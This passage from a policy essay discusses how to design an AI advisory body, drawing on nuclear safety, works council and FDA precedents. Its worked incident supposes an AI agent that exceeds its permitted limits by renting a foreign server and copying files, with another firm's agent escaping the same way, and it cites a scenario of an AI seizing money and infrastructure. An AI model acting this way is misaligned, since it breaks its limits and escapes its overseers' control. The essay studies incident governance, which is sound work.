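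This is a strong argument against handing over weights, and a fair one against letting hundreds of organisations use a model before its safeguards are ready. It is a weaker defence of what happened in 2026. An outsider that lets an American company examine its power grid's software shows that company, and perhaps the American government, where the grid is vulnerable. Some governments would rather do without the help. Attackers will also get comparable models before long, and foreign defenders can't prepare as well as American ones until they have access.

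Caution also does not explain why more than 100 American organisations regained Mythos 5 in June while ENISA waited until September. A small team of government testers working under agreed security rules probably poses less risk than a Fortune 500 company with tens of thousands of employees. If access had depended only on risk, AISI would have been one of the first to see Mythos 5.1.

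## What would the rules of an AI advisory body have to settle?

The members of an advisory body can't overrule the holder, so their influence depends on what the rules entitle them to see, how early they see it and what answer they get. The founding rules also have to settle who belongs, who sets the agenda, what changes in an emergency and how a member leaves.

Other fields have already had to answer most of these questions for advisers who don't make the final decision. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to advise the US energy secretary on safety at sites that handle nuclear weapons, plutonium and radioactive waste. European Works Councils let employees' representatives comment on major decisions by multinational companies. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts for advice on new medicines.

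### Who belongs

A small group can meet quickly and keep secrets, while a large one can represent more of the people at risk. The European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum* reports that the forum for the EU's AI law has 174 members, from more than 700 applications. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026), they represent a balance of industry, start-ups, civil society and other groups. A group like this suits advice on technical standards, but developers would not tell it about flaws they had not yet repaired.

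Members could also be independent experts. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a UN committee of experts with no direct ties to industry or government, and a separate council for companies. That works for a body that reviews evidence, but one that handles accidents needs developers and governments as members, because they have the information and can act on it.

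The first appointments matter a lot. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) compared technology companies' advisory boards. Google shut down its external council a week after announcing it, following protests over some of the members. The paper suggests that a special committee choose the first members and that the board choose later ones, so that the company can't gradually steer it.

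Governments and developers would presumably name their own delegates, but the rules have to settle who decides which governments and developers may join. Existing members could use a free choice to keep out a small competitor or a critical government, while open membership could let in a developer with poor security. Publishing a security standard and admitting every applicant that meets it would largely address both problems.

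### What must the holder disclose, and when?

The rules could let whoever holds the information decide whether to disclose it, list the events that members must disclose, or give members a general right to information. A list is probably the best start for AI. It might include theft of model weights, a model acting outside its permitted limits, and a planned release of a model with a dangerous new ability. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose that the two countries develop shared definitions of risks and incidents, and rules for notifying each other. The two governments have not yet publicly agreed on what should trigger an alert.

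The Safety Board's history shows how whoever holds the information can narrow access to it without changing the founding law. In 1996 the Energy Department worked with the Board on a manual for dealing with it, but in May 2018 the department replaced the manual with an internal order written without the Board. Board staff estimated that the order could limit the Board's oversight to 29% of the facilities. Leone (2019), in *DNFSB Locked Out of Meetings at Nuke Sites After DOE Order*, reported a Board member's complaint that the department had twice in a row kept Board staff out of certain meetings at one site.

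Congress responded in December 2019 by requiring "prompt and unfettered access", with some exceptions, and the department replaced its order six months later. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) still recommended that the Board and the department sign a written agreement, because they might disagree about when the secretary could refuse information. Unlike the Board, a foreign government advising an American developer could not turn to Congress, so it would need a rule that the developer can't change the working procedures alone.

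For planned decisions, the holder has to disclose information before it has made up its mind. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2450* (2025) requires management to hear a works council's opinion and give a reasoned response before it adopts a decision. An earlier evaluation had found that the consultation process had shortcomings and that penalties were often too weak. Most of the new rules apply only from 2 January 2029, according to Lewis Silkin's *Navigating the new European Works Council Directive* (2025), so there is no evidence yet that they work better.

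### Who sets the agenda?

If only the party that holds control can call a meeting, it can avoid advice it expects to dislike. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers 409 meetings of the FDA's drug committees from 2010 to 2021. The agency's decisions matched 262 of 298 committee votes, or 88%. But the agency chose when to ask, and the number of meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021.

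The 88% doesn't show how much influence the committees had. The experts may have persuaded the FDA, predicted what it would do anyway, or sat on committees that it had organised to get the answer it wanted. The FDA eventually approved 20 of the 60 new drugs that committees had voted against, usually without consulting them again. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of this research, interprets this as the FDA avoiding scrutiny before controversial reversals. Another possible explanation is that new evidence had appeared, since many of these approvals came years later.

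*Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* offers a rough check on whether the choice of members decides the result. It found that half the voting members were temporary. Their recommendations matched the agency's action 87.5% of the time, compared with 80.7% for permanent members, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is mildly reassuring about the members, but it doesn't help with questions the agency never puts to a committee.

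An AI advisory body could let any two members call a meeting or add an item to the agenda. Schuett and colleagues warn that a board can't respond properly to emergencies if it can meet only when the company asks. The holder might complain that these requests waste time, but a limit on their number would address that.

### Staff and secrets

Members without technical staff have to rely on what the technology's holder tells them. According to the U.S. State Department telegram on the 1965 meeting of NATO defence ministers, the briefings by NATO's own staff described existing arrangements but didn't analyse their gaps. Several ministers concluded that governments would have to do the staff work. The United States, which already held the weapons, had the most to offer.

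Schuett and colleagues point out that a company can also bury important information in long documents or deliver it late. They suggest checking several sources against each other and hiring outside experts when necessary. A small shared technical staff would help governments that have no testing institute, and members with their own experts could still bring them.

The rules would have to settle who pays for this staff. Meta funds its Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, several years in advance through a trust. This makes it harder for Meta to punish an unwelcome decision by cutting the board's budget. An AI body could likewise collect members' fees several years in advance and hold them in a trust.

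The staff also need rules for storing what they receive. South Korea and the United States took almost three years to sign security guidelines for their nuclear group, and an AI body should settle its own before the first exchange. Sending every member a copy is convenient but gives thieves more targets, so members could keep summaries on their own systems and read detailed logs at the developer's office. Competing developers should keep the material away from their sales and product teams.

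The holder of safety information will be tempted to mark all of it secret. Under the European Union directive, management must give a reason for requiring secrecy when it shares information with a works council, and the restriction lasts only as long as that reason holds. Management can withhold information altogether only if sharing it would seriously harm the company. A similar rule for AI would open most incident reports to a wider audience once the developer had fixed the flaw.

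### What the holder owes in reply

Advice is easy to ignore if nobody has to answer it. The U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023) makes the Safety Board awkward to ignore without giving it a veto. The Board sends the secretary a draft for comment at least 30 days before making its formal recommendation. After the Board publishes the recommendation, the secretary has 45 days to accept or reject it in writing, though the Board may allow up to 45 more.

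If the secretary rejects any of the Board's advice, the Board must reaffirm or revise it. The secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, publish the reasons and send them to Congress. The Department of Energy (2021) published such a decision on a recommendation about its nuclear safety requirements.

Those periods add up to 105 days, not counting extensions or time for the Board to reconsider. AI developers would find this far too slow. Seven days for an ordinary reply and two in an emergency would be more realistic. The reply should go to the members' ministers and chief executives as well as their technical staff.

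Schuett and colleagues think binding decisions would probably make a company's board more effective, but expect many companies to refuse them. The HR Policy Association (2025), an employers' group, stresses that works councils can't block or delay a decision, even by withholding their opinion. An AI advisory body similarly needs a deadline for its members to give their opinions. Without one, a government could in effect veto a decision by failing to make up its mind.

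### When time is short

The law lets the Safety Board skip its usual procedure when a recommendation concerns an imminent or severe threat to public health and safety. The Board then sends the recommendation to the president and the energy secretary at the same time. The secretary gives the president an opinion, but the president makes the decision and explains it to Congress.

In 1965 the NATO ministers also heard a proposal from Turkey to let commanders use tactical nuclear weapons in an emergency without political consultation. Italy proposed a "political state of vigilance", a low-key alert that the allies could declare before any military alert. Italy's idea would suit AI better. A developer could declare an early alert when a model behaves oddly in testing, and members could have staff ready before anything went wrong.

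Some emergencies will leave no time even for that. The legal affairs site Lawfare published a scenario in which an AI system starts accumulating money on stock markets and trying to enter critical infrastructure, leaving China and the United States only minutes to respond. The rules should therefore let a developer stop a model without consulting anyone. Members' advice is most useful for the decision to restart it, which can usually wait.

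### Leaving and suspension

A member that leaves the body should not disclose what it learned there. The rules could require 90 days' notice, the return of stored material and continued secrecy. Schuett and colleagues would allow a board to remove a member only by a special majority and for a special reason, never for the substance of the member's decisions. An AI body could apply the same conditions to suspending a member for leaking. It should still warn a suspended government about an AI agent loose in that country's networks.

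Resignation can be a useful protest, but it ends whatever influence an adviser had. Nine of the 11 members of a board advising Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board.

Vacancies can stop a body from giving advice even if no one suspends it. The Safety Board has five seats, which the president fills with the Senate's approval. In January 2025 it fell to two members and lost its quorum. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) warned that with one member the board could no longer issue recommendations or hold hearings. According to Shetty's *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (2025), the board fell to one member that October, though it continued some of its work. A rule that members stay until their successors arrive would reduce this risk.

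### A worked incident

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, and two governments, Home and Partner, belong to an advisory body. A is based in Home. One of its AI agents is allowed to work only on A's own computers. At hour 0, an engineer finds that the agent has rented a server in Partner and copied files to it. The deadlines below are illustrative.

| Time | Who learns of it | What they receive | What they may advise | Who decides |
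|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | A's duty officer | The engineer's alert | Nothing yet | A stops the agent |
| Hour 2 | Both governments and the server's owner | A call and a short notice: what happened, where, and whether it has stopped | How to contain it | A for its own systems, each government for public warnings |
| Hour 6 | B and C | A technical warning without customer data or training methods | Possible repairs | B and C decide whether to pause their own agents |
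| Hour 24 | All members | A first written report and supervised access to the logs | Which tests to run | A |
| Hour 36 | All members, at an emergency meeting | Answers from A's engineers | Whether to restart the agent, and on what conditions | Nobody yet |
| Hour 48 | All members | A's written reply to each recommendation | They may record disagreement | A's chief executive decides whether to restart |
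| Day 30 | All members | A full report | Changes to A's safeguards | A |

A warns the partner government early because its officials might otherwise mistake the agent for a foreign attack. A warns B and C four hours later, which gives it time to remove commercial secrets from the warning. If A can't stop the agent, A should call everyone immediately.

The first report will be incomplete. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) introduced draft guidance on a future duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI. According to the law firm Freshfields, a company that can't tell within two days whether a disruption is irreversible should send an initial report anyway. A 24-hour deadline is stricter, but A has to report only what it knows by then.

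At the emergency meeting, Partner asks for the model weights so that its own institute can find out why the agent broke its limits. A refuses because the founding text bars members from receiving weights, but the text also requires A to offer another way to answer Partner's question. By hour 72, Partner's testers can run their own tasks on the model using A's machines. If they find this inadequate, they can say so in writing, and A must reply. The other members can't vote to make A hand over the weights. Home might be able to demand them under its own laws, but it would then be acting as a regulator.

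### If disclosure is optional

A takes the same first step because it also wants to stop the agent. Its lawyers then advise it to wait. On day 9, Partner's officials discover the server and start investigating a suspected foreign attack. On day 12, one of B's agents escapes in the same way because nobody warned B. A tells the members on day 60, which is sooner than Australia learned of its Medicare break-in. By then, the members can advise on little except preventing another incident.

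A has a reason to stay silent about an incident. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that reporting it does A 10 units of harm through embarrassment and lost sales. If a hidden incident comes out half the time and does the same harm, silence does A 5 units of harm on average. A penalty of 10 for each hidden incident that comes out would make silence as harmful to A as reporting, because 0.5 × (10 + 10) = 10, so the body would need a penalty of more than 10 to make reporting the better choice. The penalty could be a payment set by contract.

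Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* quotes a supporter of compulsory disclosure, who argued that when companies hide security problems, only the attackers know about them. But a penalty for hiding incidents may tempt A not to look for them, so the rules would have to require monitoring as well.

### When does each side stay?

An outsider stays while the value of consultation (V), times the chance that the holder honours it (p), exceeds the value of its own capability (W) minus the cost of building it (K):

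p × V > W − K

The cost includes sanctions and lost allies as well as money. The numbers here are invented and only illustrate the condition.

| | Reliable holder | Unreliable holder, cheaper technology |
|---|---|---|
| Value of consultation (V) | 40 | 40 |
| Chance the holder honours it (p) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Expected value of staying (p × V) | 32 | 16 |
| Value of own capability (W) | 100 | 100 |
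| Cost of building it (K) | 80 | 70 |
| Net value of building (W − K) | 20 | 30 |
| Result | Stays | Leaves |

The holder's unreliability alone would drive the outsider away, since 16 is less than 20. Cheaper technology alone would not, because 32 is still more than 30. But if the cost fell to 55, building would be worth 45, which is more than the 40 that even a holder that always consulted could offer.

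The condition leaves out the important possibility that an outsider can attend every meeting while building its own model. The South Korean polls suggest that more reliable consultation may not reduce the wish for an independent capability.

The holder keeps sharing as long as the reassurance it gains is worth more than the expected loss from a leak. Suppose the reassurance is worth 30 and a leak would mean a loss of 200. If the chance of a leak is 10%, the expected loss is 20, so the holder shares. If every member stores copies and the chance doubles to 20%, the expected loss rises to 40 and the holder stops.

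Letting members read the most sensitive files only at the holder's office might bring the chance back to 10%. It would also make consultation less useful, perhaps reducing its value from 40 to 35. A reliable holder's offer would still be worth 0.8 × 35 = 28 to the outsider, more than the 20 it would get by building, so both sides would stay.

### Signs that the body has become ceremonial

An advisory body can go on meeting long after the holder has stopped considering its advice. Members can look for several signs of this, though each could have an innocent explanation.

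| Sign | What to count | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Late notice | Days between receiving papers and the holder's decision | The decision was urgent |
| No written replies | Share of recommendations answered on time | Members made few recommendations |
| Falling rank of delegates | Job titles at each meeting | The work has become routine |
| Fewer meetings | Meetings and emergency calls per year | There were fewer difficult cases |
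| Less access | Refused requests and the typical wait for documents | The rules exempt the material |
| Empty seats | Vacancies and how long they last | Appointments are slow |
| No second meeting after negative advice | Decisions against advice without a new consultation | The holder gave full reasons the first time |

Some of these are easy to measure. GAO's 2020 report compared how long two parts of the Energy Department took to answer the Safety Board's document requests at one site. Board officials told GAO during a later review that empty seats might lead the department to take the Board's letters less seriously.

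How often the holder follows advice is a poor measure by itself, because the figure can stay high while the holder asks the advisers fewer questions, as happened at the FDA. It helps to count the important decisions the holder made without consulting anyone. The advisers can also be at fault. GAO's 2025 review describes how quarrels among the Safety Board's members had earlier made it less effective.

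The founding text could require the staff to publish these counts every year, since none of them would reveal how a model works.
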